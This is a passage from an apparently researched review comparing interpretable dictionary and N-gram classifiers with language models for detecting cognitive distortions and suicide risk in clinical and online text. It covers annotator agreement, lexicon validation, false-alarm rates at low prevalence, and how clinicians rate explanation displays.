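For the type of distortion, none of their programs exceeded an F1 of 0.30, and they write that the low agreement limits how well a program can perform. Kolonin and Arinicheva likewise consider their 0.38 close to the limit for models that learn from these labels. But a program could be right more than 33.7% of the time even though the agreement was only 33.7%.

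Suppose that every text has one correct label, that each annotator finds it 58% of the time, and that their errors never coincide. The two will then agree on 0.58 × 0.58, or 34%, of the texts. A program that always finds the correct label will match either annotator on 58% of them. The ceiling in this example is 58%, not 34%. It would be higher still for labels that the annotators had corrected together, as Shreevastava and Foltz's annotators did by discussing their disagreements. Agreement is also a share of texts, while macro F1 is an average over categories, so the two numbers are not on the same scale. (A hand-edited version of the N-gram model scored 0.58, although partly on texts that had helped to build it.)

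The example assumes that each text has one correct label, but many texts may fit two distortions equally well. Even a perfect reader could only guess which one the annotator chose. A model trained on the dataset has an advantage on such texts because it can learn the annotators' habits. Qwen could not learn them, so its score may understate how well its answers would satisfy a therapist.

The disagreement implies that the dataset can't show which of two models is more accurate when their scores are close. Wrong or arbitrary labels lower every model's score and can hide a real difference between two models. More training texts with the same kind of labels would not help much, but having several therapists label the same test texts would.

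These texts also call for caution because, as *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) points out, a therapist would normally ask further questions before naming a distortion, and nobody can verify where the texts came from. That paper used GPT models to label the same dataset, and the models gave consistent labels across repeated runs. They were more consistent than the two annotators, but a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

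Agreement between human raters is a more useful benchmark when researchers score people and models in the same way. Sage and colleagues describe a study that did this with text messages between patients and clinicians. The human raters had an F1 of 0.63 for detecting whether a message contained any distortion, and a fine-tuned BERT, a language model closely related to RoBERTa, had an F1 of 0.62. By that measure, the model was about as good as a second rater.

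Sage and colleagues had hoped to combine the results of all 38 studies in their survey but found the studies too different in their categories, texts, metrics and amount of context. They report that instruction-following models prompted to reason step by step sometimes beat fine-tuned models on the therapist dataset, but also invented details and gave inconsistent reasons. In another study, RoBERTa did better than GPT-3.5, so results like these don't support a ranking of methods.

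### Dictionaries with and without enough training data

Low and colleagues ran a larger comparison, on topics of conversation instead of distortions. Their first dataset came from Crisis Text Line, a US text-message counseling service. For each of 13 issues, such as bullying or self-harm, the models were tested on identifying the conversations that counselors had labeled with that issue. The second dataset consisted of Reddit posts from 2025, and the models were tested on identifying which of 11 forums each post came from.

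The interpretable model was the Suicide Risk Lexicon, which has word lists for 49 risk factors. GPT-4 Turbo drafted the lists and clinicians validated them. A logistic regression then learned a weight for each list's count. The language models received only instructions, with no training examples. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which run on company servers, were used only on the public Reddit posts.

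Low and colleagues measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive text higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend on a detection threshold.

| Model | Training texts per issue | Crisis conversations | Reddit posts |
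|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 100 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 300 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| LIWC | 4,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 7B | 0 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0 | Not tested | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | Not tested | 0.91 |

With 4,000 labelled texts per issue, the lexicon had the best average on both datasets. With 300, it scored below Gemma 7B, a small model that Low and colleagues ran on their own computers, and below both commercial models. Which model is more accurate therefore depends here on how many labelled texts a service has. Few clinics have 4,000 for every problem they want to detect, and Low and colleagues note that 4,000 would be among the larger samples in clinical research. The language models' performance also depended on their size, with Gemma 2B, a smaller version of Gemma 7B, reaching only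 0.61 on the crisis conversations.

Two features of the test favored the lexicon. First, when a language model's answer was not in the required format, which happened in about 3% of cases, the researchers replaced it with a random score. Second, the test involved identifying topics, which word lists do well. Someone who writes in a forum about eating disorders will probably mention food or weight, whereas mind reading can concern any subject and need not involve any particular word.

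### Word counts in clinical notes

Two other studies from 2026 compared ways of turning clinical notes into numbers. The traditional way is to count unigrams and bigrams. The newer way is to use a language model to convert each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In both studies, a separate program then made the prediction from these numbers.

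Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, studied 27,241 US veterans, of whom 4,584 had died by suicide. They matched each veteran who had died to about five living veterans from the same facility with similar scores on REACH-VET, the algorithm that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to find patients at high risk. To distinguish the two groups, the models therefore needed information from the notes that REACH-VET had not captured. Levy and colleagues removed all notes from the last six days before each death so that the models could not rely on notes about the death or the final crisis.

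One study of suicide among veterans divided patients into three levels of risk and used notes from the last 30, 90 or 270 days, which gave nine comparisons. The best of three language models beat word counts in seven, tied in one and lost in one. The highest AUROC from text alone was 0.644, which means that, given one veteran who died by suicide and one who did not, the model would give the higher score to the wrong person more than a third of the time.

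The count of seven wins in nine comparisons overstates the language models' advantage, because each comparison sets the best of three language-model scores against a single word-count score. Clinical BigBird, which Levy and colleagues describe as the strongest of the three overall, beat word counts in five comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. In six of the nine comparisons, the gap between the best language model and word counts was smaller than the standard error of either score.

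Adding 61 facts from patients' records, such as age, diagnoses and prescriptions, helped far more than changing the text model, raising AUROC by about 16% on average. For high-risk patients and notes from the last 30 days, switching from word counts to the best language model raised AUROC from 0.604 to 0.611, while adding the patient data to word counts raised it to 0.751, the highest score in the study. A service with limited time would probably gain more from linking texts to records than from replacing its text model.

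The language models may do better than this with a different setup. Levy and colleagues did not fine-tune them, partly because their secure computing environment lacked the capacity. They also describe removing common words such as "the" and "was" from the notes before any model processed them, which removes some of the context a language model is designed to use.

Results were even closer in psychiatric coding. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) used 79,048 short descriptions by Spanish health professionals, to which experts had assigned one or more of 85 diagnostic codes. The paper reports micro F1, which pools all decisions and so gives common codes more influence than macro F1 does.

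| Text representation and classifier | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts, neural network | 0.844 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3 8B embeddings, decision trees | 0.838 | 0.749 |
| e5-large embeddings, decision trees | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| e5-large, fine-tuned | 0.866 | 0.804 |

The fine-tuned language model scored highest on both micro F1 and macro F1. Without fine-tuning, e5-large scored higher than word counts on micro F1 but lower on macro F1, so its advantage was limited to the common codes. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) scored slightly lower than word counts on both measures.

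This task was easy for word counts because professionals often name the disorder in their descriptions, and the researchers had replaced any abbreviated codes with full diagnosis names. Patients, by contrast, rarely name their distortions. Ortega and colleagues also found that word counts do worse when a description conveys a symptom indirectly.

Neither study tested a readable model. Levy and colleagues fed their word counts into hundreds of combined decision trees, and the best word-count result in the coding study came from a neural network. With the same counts, a simpler set of decision trees reached a micro F1 of only 0.58. The studies do suggest that words and short phrases contain most of the information these models used, but a linear model that a clinician can read may extract less of it.

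### The case for a readable model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a prominent advocate of readable models for high-stakes decisions, argues that they often perform as well as opaque ones. When they do, she says, people should use them rather than settle for explanations of an opaque model.

The distortion experiment fits her argument. If the N-gram model and Qwen 2.5 make about equally many errors, the N-gram model has several advantages. A therapist can see which entries caused an error and remove them. The same text always gets the same score, which Low and colleagues say is hard to guarantee with a generative language model. The program also runs on an ordinary laptop. Kolonin and Arinicheva call language models impractical for this task.

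The argument depends on the models being equally accurate, and so far the evidence for that is weak. An experiment that can't detect a difference doesn't show that there is none, especially with labels this noisy. The tie was also with a small language model given a bare prompt. A stronger model, or the same one given definitions and a few examples, might do clearly better.

### The case for a language model

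Low and colleagues prefer language models even though a trained lexicon performed best in their own comparison. Their main reasons are that a language model needs no labelled texts and can use context. Psychologists study thousands of states and symptoms, and nobody will label thousands of texts for each. A lexicon also overlooks negation, treats "very sad" and "sort of sad" alike, and misses deliberate misspellings such as "s3lf harm3d", which a language model would probably recognize.

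Whether a message shows a distortion often depends on what came before it. "They hate me" may be mind reading, or it may follow a description of months of bullying. Sage and colleagues cite a study in which adding the preceding messages raised a language model's F1 for detecting distortions from 0.68 to 0.73. An N-gram classifier gains little from earlier messages because it can count their words but can't use them to interpret the current message.

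Low and colleagues also argue that explaining a prediction matters less the closer the model performs to chance. This is a serious objection to the N-gram models for distortions. When half or more of the detections are wrong, a highlighted phrase accurately shows why the program made a mistake, but the therapist still has to deal with the mistake. Readability helps if someone uses it to remove the causes of errors, but a more accurate model might make that work unnecessary.

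### Privacy, hardware and cost

A dictionary does not always have a privacy advantage over a language model, because a service can download a language model and run it on its own computers. Low and colleagues did this with the crisis conversations. Gemma 2B took 10 hours to process their texts on one graphics card, and Gemma 7B took 16 hours on a more powerful one. Fine-tuning takes even more hardware and time, and Ortega and colleagues fine-tuned only one of their eight language models because of the cost.

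For a small practice, most of the expense of a language model comes at the start, from buying a suitable computer and finding someone to set it up. For a hospital with millions of records, the cost of processing each text adds up, and Low and colleagues accept this as a reason to use a lexicon.

Low and colleagues suggest running a lexicon alongside a language model to catch messages the model misses. This seems clearly worthwhile for suicidal language, since the lexicon costs almost nothing to run and a missed message could lead to a death. The lexicon will also add false alarms, so someone must have time to read them.

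### Models between the two

Several designs try to combine a dictionary's readability with a language model's knowledge of which phrases mean similar things.

The simplest is construct-text similarity, which Low and colleagues developed from earlier methods. It starts with a dictionary, say for suicidal thoughts, and splits the text into clauses. It then computes an embedding for each dictionary entry and each clause, and measures how similar every clause is to every entry. The highest similarity is the score. A dictionary with "suicide attempt" can therefore detect "tried to take my own life". The program can show the most similar clause and entry, but nobody can tell from the embeddings why the two count as similar.

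This method used no training texts and can run without a graphics card. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the crisis conversations, the same as Gemma 7B, but its 0.83 on Reddit was well below the commercial models' 0.91. Like a dictionary, it takes little account of context. For example, "I would never attempt suicide" may well get a high score because it is so close in meaning to the entry.

*Micromodels for Efficient, Explainable, and Reusable Systems* (Lee, An and colleagues, 2021) divides the task among many small programs called micromodels, each of which detects one thing, such as all-or-nothing thinking, poor appetite or the name of an antidepressant. Some are keyword lists, while others use a language model. The one for labeling, for example, reports a match when a tweet is similar enough to any of its 106 example sentences. For each micromodel, the system then calculates the share of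 a person's tweets that matched and looks for periods with many matches close together. A final classifier uses a curve that people can inspect to convert each measure into points, then adds up the points. In a test on depression, the curve for labeling rose steeply once more than about 0.75% of a person's tweets matched, or roughly 23 tweets out of 3,000.

Lee and colleagues compared this system with logistic regression on tweets by 1,146 people. The system was only slightly better at telling users with depression from controls, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.80. Another team's earlier system had reached 0.90. For post-traumatic stress disorder, this system was much better than logistic regression, with 0.94 against 0.82. It also kept most of its accuracy when trained on a quarter to half of the data, which is useful where labels are scarce.

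The system had 20 micromodels, so a clinician could check it by reading a few dozen curves and the tweets behind them instead of thousands of weights. But Lee and colleagues did not test the micromodels individually because they found suitable test sets too difficult to build. So the curve for labeling may be easy to read but reflect something that a therapist would not call labeling.

A third design, Aug-Linear, from the Aug-imodels family, uses a language model only to set the weights. The language model converts each N-gram g into an embedding e(g). Training finds one list of numbers, w, for all N-grams, and the weight of each N-gram is the single number w · e(g). Once the weights are in a table, the program no longer needs the language model and scores texts by adding up the weights, as logistic regression does.

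The benefit is that a phrase's weight also depends on training texts that contain similar phrases. If "worthless" is common in the training texts and "unworthy" is rare, "unworthy" still gets a similar weight because the two have similar embeddings. This should also make the weights of rare phrases less erratic than in Kolonin and Arinicheva's model, where a single training text can give an N-gram the highest possible weight. However, an auditor can no longer trace a weight to counts in the training texts. If "left leg" had a high weight, the auditor couldn't tell from the table of weights whether the cause was the labels or what the language model had learned about similar phrases.

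## How experts validate a dictionary before it is used

A model can make many mistakes even when experts rate its dictionary highly. In the best-documented case, from an Israeli crisis chat service, two suicide specialists agreed closely with each other about the dictionary's categories and rated its phrases highly, but a model built on those phrases missed half of the most urgent chats.

### How clinicians rated the entries

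*Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models* (Low, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Suicide Risk Lexicon. To validate it, clinicians scored each entry that GPT-4 Turbo had drafted on how prototypical it was of its risk factor, with 3 as the top score. A prototypical entry comes to mind first and seldom means anything else. For example, "anorexia" is highly prototypical of eating disorders, and "didn't eat much" is less so.

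Such a score is more useful than a yes or no, because developers can keep the weaker entries for wide coverage and use only the strongest ones where false alarms would cause serious problems. It also helps people interpret results. Low and colleagues point out that "cut" is a less prototypical entry for borderline personality disorder than "BPD". If most of the matches come from "cut", a high score for borderline personality disorder may only mean that people wrote about cutting.

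Anyone who adopts a dictionary drafted by a language model should find out how many clinicians rated each entry, whether they worked independently and what share of the entries they rejected. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the draft was good or that the clinicians skimmed it. Mixing some deliberately wrong entries into the list would show which.

Wrong entries are also much easier to notice than missing ones. For his dissertation, *Speech and text psychometrics*, Low (2024) asked people with suicidal thoughts to describe them in their own words over several days. The answers captured suicidal thinking that rating scales missed, so they would be a good place to look for entries that clinicians and language models leave out.

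In *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025) built the Israeli dictionary for Sahar, a service in which trained volunteers chat with people in distress. They first wrote phrases for the risk factors in the main theories of suicide, then drew on validated questionnaires, and finally read 200 real chats, chosen at random, for further expressions. The shortest category has 20 phrases and the longest more than 400. *SAGE* (2026) reports using a related version with more than 4,000 phrases in 20 categories. At ten seconds per phrase, one expert would need about eleven hours to read that version.

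Two experts in suicidology then independently read 50 random chats and assigned the relevant sentences to the dictionary's categories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.811, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would agree on 10% of the sentences by chance, this kappa means they agreed on 83%. Their agreement was far higher than that between annotators classifying types of cognitive distortion, perhaps because "trying to relieve myself through cutting" is easier to classify than a thought that could be mind reading or overgeneralization.

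The same experts used another 50 chats to rate how relevant the phrases were to their categories, and the average rating was 4.14 out of 5. The average could be this high even with many bad entries. It would be about the same if one phrase in five had the lowest possible rating and the rest averaged 4.9. A list of the lowest-rated phrases would be more useful to a clinician.

Kappa measured how well two people agreed, and the ratings concerned phrases already in the dictionary, so neither check measured whether the program finds the right chats.

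### From approved phrases to real conversations

Levi-Belz and colleagues tested this separately on 3,309 chats from suicidal people. In 312 of them, volunteers and their supervisors had judged the danger so immediate that they called in the police or the child protection service. A logistic regression based on the number of phrases from each category identified these urgent chats with an AUROC of 0.69, a precision of 47% and a recall of 49%. Since only 9% of the chats were urgent, this precision is far better than chance, but a service could not rely on the model because it missed about half of the urgent chats.

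The volunteers' labels deserve some trust. Three clinical psychologists classified 600 of the service's chats as non-suicidal, suicidal or urgent without seeing those labels, and their classifications agreed with the volunteers' with a kappa of 0.73. But the urgent label records a decision by the service, and some people may have hidden from the volunteer that they were in danger.

How a service defines its labels can also favor a dictionary. In *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, another study of Sahar chats, the label for suicide risk required the person to directly state thoughts of ending their life. A dictionary of direct statements would do well on such labels, but the test would not show whether it also finds people who only hint at these thoughts.

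Expert approval of a category doesn't determine how the model weights it either. In the Sahar model, more phrases about active suicidal thoughts with a plan made the urgent label more likely (odds ratio 1.77), while more phrases about being a burden to others (0.88) or about depressive symptoms (0.81) made it less likely. The experts may have been right that the last group of phrases expresses depression, but everyone in this comparison was suicidal, so depressed language did little to distinguish the people in immediate danger.

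Two analyses using the Suicide Risk Lexicon disagree on the relative importance of active suicidal thoughts and depressed mood. Low, Rankin and colleagues found that active suicidal thoughts were a stronger sign of imminent risk. Low and colleagues used the lexicon's most prototypical entries in a different kind of model and found that depressed mood was more than twice as important. In that model, mentions of police and incarceration ranked fourth among all variables, possibly because the outcome was a call to the emergency services, which led the conversation to the police. Clinicians should therefore be wary of treating such a ranking as a fact about suicide.

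### A dictionary for teenagers

Experts also need to know how the target group writes. Lifeline Australia, a crisis helpline, built its word lists for distress and suicidality with researchers, service providers and people with lived experience, as *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* describes. A dictionary for text written by teenagers has to include slang and emojis that an adult clinician may never have seen.

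*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* expanded earlier lists for adults into a suicide lexicon for young people and tested it on 121,515 labelled entries that adolescents had typed on their phones. The lexicon had higher sensitivity (recall) and precision than dictionaries not designed for young people. It also did better than a language model given a few examples in its prompt. In two further groups with 419 adolescents and more than six million entries, those with current suicidal thoughts or a history of suicidality used more of the lexicon's language.

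The lexicon was therefore good at finding text about suicide, but people who read the matches found that most did not express the writer's own serious, current suicidal thoughts. Some were jokes, exaggerations or messages comforting a friend.

*In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) compared the lexicon with clinical reading in five adolescents hospitalized for suicidal crises. Two experienced clinicians read everything each adolescent had typed in the ten days before admission and noted events such as conflicts, substance use and suicidal thoughts. Suicide-related language rose above the adolescent's own average in four of the five cases, including an elevenfold rise in one case on the day before admission. The fifth adolescent, who had attempted suicide, showed no such rise.

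The increases often coincided with suicidal thoughts that the clinicians had noted, which supports the dictionary, but they also occurred on days without a crisis. Treves and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancies to missing context. The phones recorded only what the adolescent typed, and the programs could not follow a conversation from one entry to the next as the clinicians did. Because all five participants had been hospitalized, the study can't show how often such increases would occur in adolescents who never reach a crisis.

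### Testing coverage with a list of typical phrases

A classifier can have a serious gap that barely affects its score on a held-out test set. Suppose the test set contains 300 conversations about eating disorders, and "anorexia" is the only clear sign in six of them. A classifier that ignores the word will miss those six, which lowers its recall by only two percentage points, but a clinician who tried the word would consider the classifier broken.

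Low and colleagues propose content-validity test sets to find such gaps. Content validity is how fully a measure covers the range of expressions of what it is meant to measure. Each test set is a list of highly prototypical phrases, which all count equally however rare they are in real texts.

To build a test set for mind reading, a service would first write down a definition of the term. Therapists would then collect phrases from textbooks, their own experience and clients, and each would independently rate how typical every phrase is of mind reading. Only phrases that every therapist gave the top rating would enter the test set. "They must think I'm stupid" might qualify, while "they looked at me" would not, because it describes something the writer saw. A researcher would then run every phrase in the set through the model and calculate the share it detects. If the model detected 34 of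 40 phrases, the score would be 0.85, and the therapists could read the six it missed.

Low and colleagues scored their models this way on the issues from crisis conversations. Four of them had the same AUROC of 0.82 but very different coverage:

| Model | AUROC | Typical phrases detected, average | Worst issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC, 4,000 training texts | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Similarity to one phrase per issue | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
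| Similarity to many phrases per issue | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon, 4,000 training texts | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

More training data did not fix the gaps in LIWC, which detected 80% of the phrases after 100 training texts and 77% after 4,000.

The near-perfect scores of the Suicide Risk Lexicon and of the model with many phrases are partly circular, because the test phrases came from the lexicon. The scores mainly show that each model uses the entries it contains. A fairer test would use phrases from clinicians who have not seen the dictionary.

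The score also counts only misses, so a model that flags everything would get a perfect score. Gemma 2B detected 92% of the phrases, but its AUROC on real conversations was only 0.61. Low and colleagues suggest also checking that the models for other categories do not respond to the phrases. A service could add ordinary phrases that resemble the target, such as "she thinks it's Tuesday" for mind reading, and count how many the model flags.

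Testing phrases on their own can overstate the performance of a model that divides by text length, as Kolonin and Arinicheva's does. With their formula, a text containing only a two-word entry with a weight of 0.30 scores 0.75, well above a threshold of 0.60. A 20-token sentence containing the same entry and no other matches scores 0.30, so the model misses it. Low and colleagues mention that each phrase can also be placed in several generated sentences. A model of this kind should be tested this way, with sentences about as long as clients' real messages.

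Word frequencies in text from the intended setting can reveal gaps in a dictionary that experts overlook. In *Using General-purpose Sentiment Lexicons for Suicide Risk Assessment in Electronic Health Records*, Bittar, Velupillai and colleagues (2021) compared notes written before suicide attempts with notes on other patients, 198,451 texts in all. They listed the words that were clearly more frequent in one group and checked which of them were in six general dictionaries of positive and negative language.

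The dictionaries contained few of the words typical of the notes written before suicide attempts, with a recall between 0.04 and 0.36. Their precision was between 0.53 and 0.68, but a random choice of words would have done about as well, because 70% of all the words on the list came from those notes. This comparison does not account for the extra weight Bittar and colleagues gave to the most typical words.

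An expert still needs to read the lists. "Overdose" was more than five times as frequent before suicide attempts and clearly belongs in a dictionary of suicide risk. "Ward" and "staff" were also near the top, but they probably show that many of the patients were already in hospital.

### How often ordinary writing matches

A phrase that is a plausible sign of distress can also have many innocent uses. *Examining Passively Collected Smartphone-Based Data in the Days Prior to Psychiatric Hospitalization* used a crisis dictionary of 227 words and phrases, including "rope" and "drown". Both words occur in crisis chats and in messages about sailing. Before the researchers searched the text on participants' phone screens, they had to remove the screens that showed the study's own survey, because its questions contained words about suicide.

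Anikejeva and Sirts, of the University of Tartu, searched Reddit posts for cognitive distortions using an expert dictionary, and 57.7% of the posts matched. They counted a post as distorted only if it had at least three matches for dichotomous reasoning, two for labeling, two for "should" statements, or one for any of the other nine categories. These thresholds cut the share to 29.8%.

These numbers depend heavily on the threshold the researchers chose. Using the 95th percentile of the controls' match counts instead of the 75th would have raised the threshold for dichotomous reasoning to nine matches, removing many posts with all-or-nothing language, while the threshold for catastrophizing would have stayed at one. Anikejeva and Sirts listed these alternatives but did not systematically test how they would change the comparison between groups.

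Anikejeva and Sirts express the difference between the diagnosed groups (44.5% distorted posts) and the controls (28.5%) as Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 · arcsin(√p₁) − 2 · arcsin(√p₂)

The study's effect size (Cohen's h) was 0.34, between the conventional values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). It ranged from 0.02 for catastrophizing to 0.34 for dichotomous reasoning across categories, and from 0.29 for autism to 0.42 for eating disorders across diagnoses. The nine diagnoses had such similar profiles that the markers would be of little use for telling them apart.

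An h of 0.34 is evidence that diagnosed users, as a group, wrote such phrases more often, but it is little help in classifying a single post. Diagnosed users wrote 8% of all the posts in the study and about 12% of those that counted as distorted. So if a program picked out a distorted post, the odds would still be more than seven to one that a control user had written it. Anikejeva and Sirts consider their methods too weak to judge individuals.

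Even the comparison of groups may be flawed. The method counts matches per post without adjusting for length, so diagnosed users' language would seem more distorted if they wrote longer posts. Comparing posts of similar length would test this.

As a second check, Anikejeva and Sirts fine-tuned RoBERTa on the therapist dataset and applied it to the same posts. It flagged 3.1% of them, again with a higher rate in the diagnosed groups (9.4%) than among controls (2.5%). This difference, an h of about 0.31, is close to the dictionary's result. The agreement gives the dictionary some support, but this RoBERTa had a macro F1 of only 0.07 to 0.08 for the individual distortions on held-out texts, and both methods could be detecting something other than distortions, such as length or a generally negative tone.

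### A surge in distortions, or a change in the books

The same dictionary caused a public dispute when researchers applied it to historical texts. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) searched for its entries in more than 14 million books from the past 125 years. They found that the entries had become much more common since the 1980s, exceeding their levels during the Great Depression and both world wars. They suggested that society had shifted towards language associated with depression and anxiety.

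Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald replied in the same year that the collection of books had changed. Google's scans contain a larger share of fiction for recent decades, and characters in fiction often talk about themselves and others. An entry such as "I am a" would then become more frequent even if novelists and scientists each wrote as before. Bollen and colleagues answered that the surge was robust and stood by their conclusion.

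The critics' objection is strong because so many of the entries are everyday first-person phrases. Resolving the dispute requires separate counts for comparable kinds of books. Therapists can't resolve it by rereading the dictionary, since both sides accept the same entries. A clinic that compares this year's chat messages with last year's intake letters has the same problem on a small scale.

### Whether detected distortions track symptoms

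Scores from a dictionary of cognitive distortions should also relate to people's mental health. Varadarajan, Lahnala and colleagues (2025) tested this for RoBERTa-based detectors in *Linking Language-based Distortion Detection to Mental Health Outcomes*. Their results don't apply directly to N-gram dictionaries, but their study design would suit a dictionary equally well.

Researchers used transcripts of clinical interviews with 536 psychiatric outpatients, whom experts had rated on seven groups of symptoms. They also used diary entries by 587 US service workers, who reported their own mood and stress. They calculated the percentage of each person's sentences that had a detected distortion, then correlated these percentages with the symptoms.

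With the better of two detectors, all the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.16 for thought disorder to 0.46 for depressed mood in the diaries. A correlation of 0.46 is high for research of this kind, but it means the detected distortions account for about a fifth of the differences in mood between people. The diary question was how participants were currently feeling, so the detector may also have picked up plain statements of sadness.

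Results for single distortions were weaker. The correlation with depressed mood was 0.32 for "should" statements and −0.07 for mind reading, although the mind-reading detector was among the best at recognizing labelled examples, with an F1 of 0.68. A model can therefore be fairly good at finding a distortion even when its output barely correlates with a person's mood.

Therapists who want to follow a client need to know whether the score rises when that client gets worse. Varadarajan and colleagues found an average within-person correlation of 0.25 for depressed mood, about half the correlation between people. People who labeled more tended to be more depressed (0.26), but they tended to label less when they were more depressed than usual (−0.23). The study did not test the within-person changes for significance, so this reversal may be due to chance. Still, a comparison between people is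 not enough to validate a tool for monitoring one person.

### False alarms when the cases are rare

Many tests use equal numbers of positive and negative texts, but positive texts are much rarer among real messages. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, only 0.06% to 0.39% of entries contained suicide-related language, even though the participants were at high risk.

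Suppose a dictionary has a sensitivity of 90%, so it detects 90% of the true cases, and a specificity of 99%, so it correctly leaves 99% of the other texts alone. Its precision depends on the prevalence, which is the share of texts that are true cases:

precision = (sensitivity · prevalence) / (sensitivity · prevalence + (1 − specificity) · (1 − prevalence))

For 100,000 texts, the results are:

| Prevalence | True cases | Correct detections | False alarms | Precision |
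|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 0.39% | 390 | 351 | 996 | 26% |
| 0.06% | 60 | 54 | 999 | 5% |

Every row uses the same dictionary. Its precision can be 99% when a developer tests it on a balanced set, yet 19 of every 20 alerts may be wrong when a clinic uses it.

Treves and colleagues studied five adolescents, who each typed about 21,000 entries in six months. At a prevalence of 0.39%, this dictionary would produce about 280 alerts per adolescent in that time, or three every two days. A clinician with 30 such patients would receive more than 45 a day. If only a quarter of the correct detections expressed a serious suicidal thought, about three of those 45 alerts would do so.

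Raising specificity improves precision much more here than raising sensitivity. At a prevalence of 0.39%, raising sensitivity to 100% would increase precision from 26% to 28%, while raising specificity to 99.9% would increase it to 78%. To reach that specificity, someone has to find the entries that cause most of the false alarms, which are often the common ones.

Readers need to know the prevalence to interpret a published precision. In their analysis of calls to the emergency services, Low and colleagues report a precision of about 0.62, averaged over all thresholds. They give the share of such calls in the test set as 9% in the text but 22% in the caption of their graph. The model's precision is about seven times what chance would give if the share is 9%, but only about three times if it is 22%.

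### What reading can catch and what needs labelled texts

A therapist who reads a dictionary can catch an entry in the wrong category, a word that names a topic instead of a way of thinking, or a missing variant, such as "they hate me" when only "he hates me" is listed. A therapist who knows the clients can also warn that "I'm dead" usually means something was funny. This review requires no data and is best done before anyone spends time on labelling.

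The list of entries doesn't show how often clients use each phrase, how often they mean it, or how many true cases contain none of the listed phrases. To measure these, people have to label messages from the setting where the service will use the model, with the usual lengths and share of true cases.

Precision is easier to estimate than recall. If therapists read 200 randomly chosen alerts and find 30 of them correct, the precision is about 15%, give or take five percentage points. Estimating recall also requires finding missed cases among the texts that the program did not flag. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample of 1,000 messages contains about two true cases, far too few to estimate recall. A sample of 121,515, the number of labelled entries in the youth study, would contain about 240.

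Few clinics can label that many messages, but a language model or a much broader dictionary can pick out possible cases for therapists to read. Therapists should also read a random sample of the remaining messages. Otherwise, cases missed by both the screening tool and the dictionary being tested would go uncounted, and the clinic would overestimate recall.

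## How clinicians read highlighted evidence and explanations

A therapist who uses a classifier sees a category, a score and some highlighted words. Researchers have asked clinicians which of these displays they prefer and, in other experiments, counted how often clinicians make the right decision with them. Clinicians clearly prefer some displays to others, but there is much less evidence that a display helps them notice when the model is wrong.

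### Which displays clinicians prefer

*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens transcripts of clinical interviews for a high risk of psychosis. A language model rewrites each part of the interview as a third-person summary, and a BERT model, rather than an N-gram classifier, then classifies the summary. SHAP gives each word a value for its influence on the result. With clinicians' help, the team developed displays that turn these values into sentences, short narratives or charts of symptoms.

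Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants then spent about ten minutes rating how interpretable seven displays were.

| Display | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Text with influential words colored | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
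| Symptom chart plus narrative | 4.32 |

The clinicians preferred sentences and narratives to isolated words. The ratings of the top four displays did not differ significantly, so the study does not show which is best.

These ratings measure preference, since no rater had to judge whether a patient was at risk or identify a wrong classification. Fong and colleagues also told the raters beforehand that the system was more than 90% accurate. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 84% of the transcripts came from people at high risk, so a program that labelled every transcript "high risk" would be about 84% accurate.

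The narratives are also further removed from the classifier's calculation than the word charts. Another language model writes them from the most influential passage and adds a patient quote, which it is instructed to choose for how clearly it illustrates the symptom. An automatic check found that 6.76% of narrative statements contradicted their source. A narrative has up to three sentences, so if these errors occur at random, roughly one narrative in five contains one.

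The low rating for word charts is discouraging for N-gram classifiers, whose natural explanation is a list of words and phrases. However, the raters saw either words without context or colored words spread over a long text. A highlighted phrase in a two-line message may be much easier to interpret.

### How well programs find the evidence

CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, runs shared tasks in which several teams work on the same problem. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which teams received 162 posts by 125 users of a Reddit forum about suicide, along with the risk level experts had assigned to each user. The teams' programs had to highlight phrases that supported this level. Two graduate students in clinical psychology had done the same by hand.

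For each passage the students had marked, the organizers found the most similar passage among the program's highlights. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, and defined recall as the average of these best-match scores. If the best matches for two passages score 0.95 and 0.85, recall is 0.90. A program could score well by highlighting entire posts, so the organizers also reported a weighted recall that penalizes long highlights. If the students marked 30 tokens and the program marked 120, recall is multiplied by 30/120, or 0.25.

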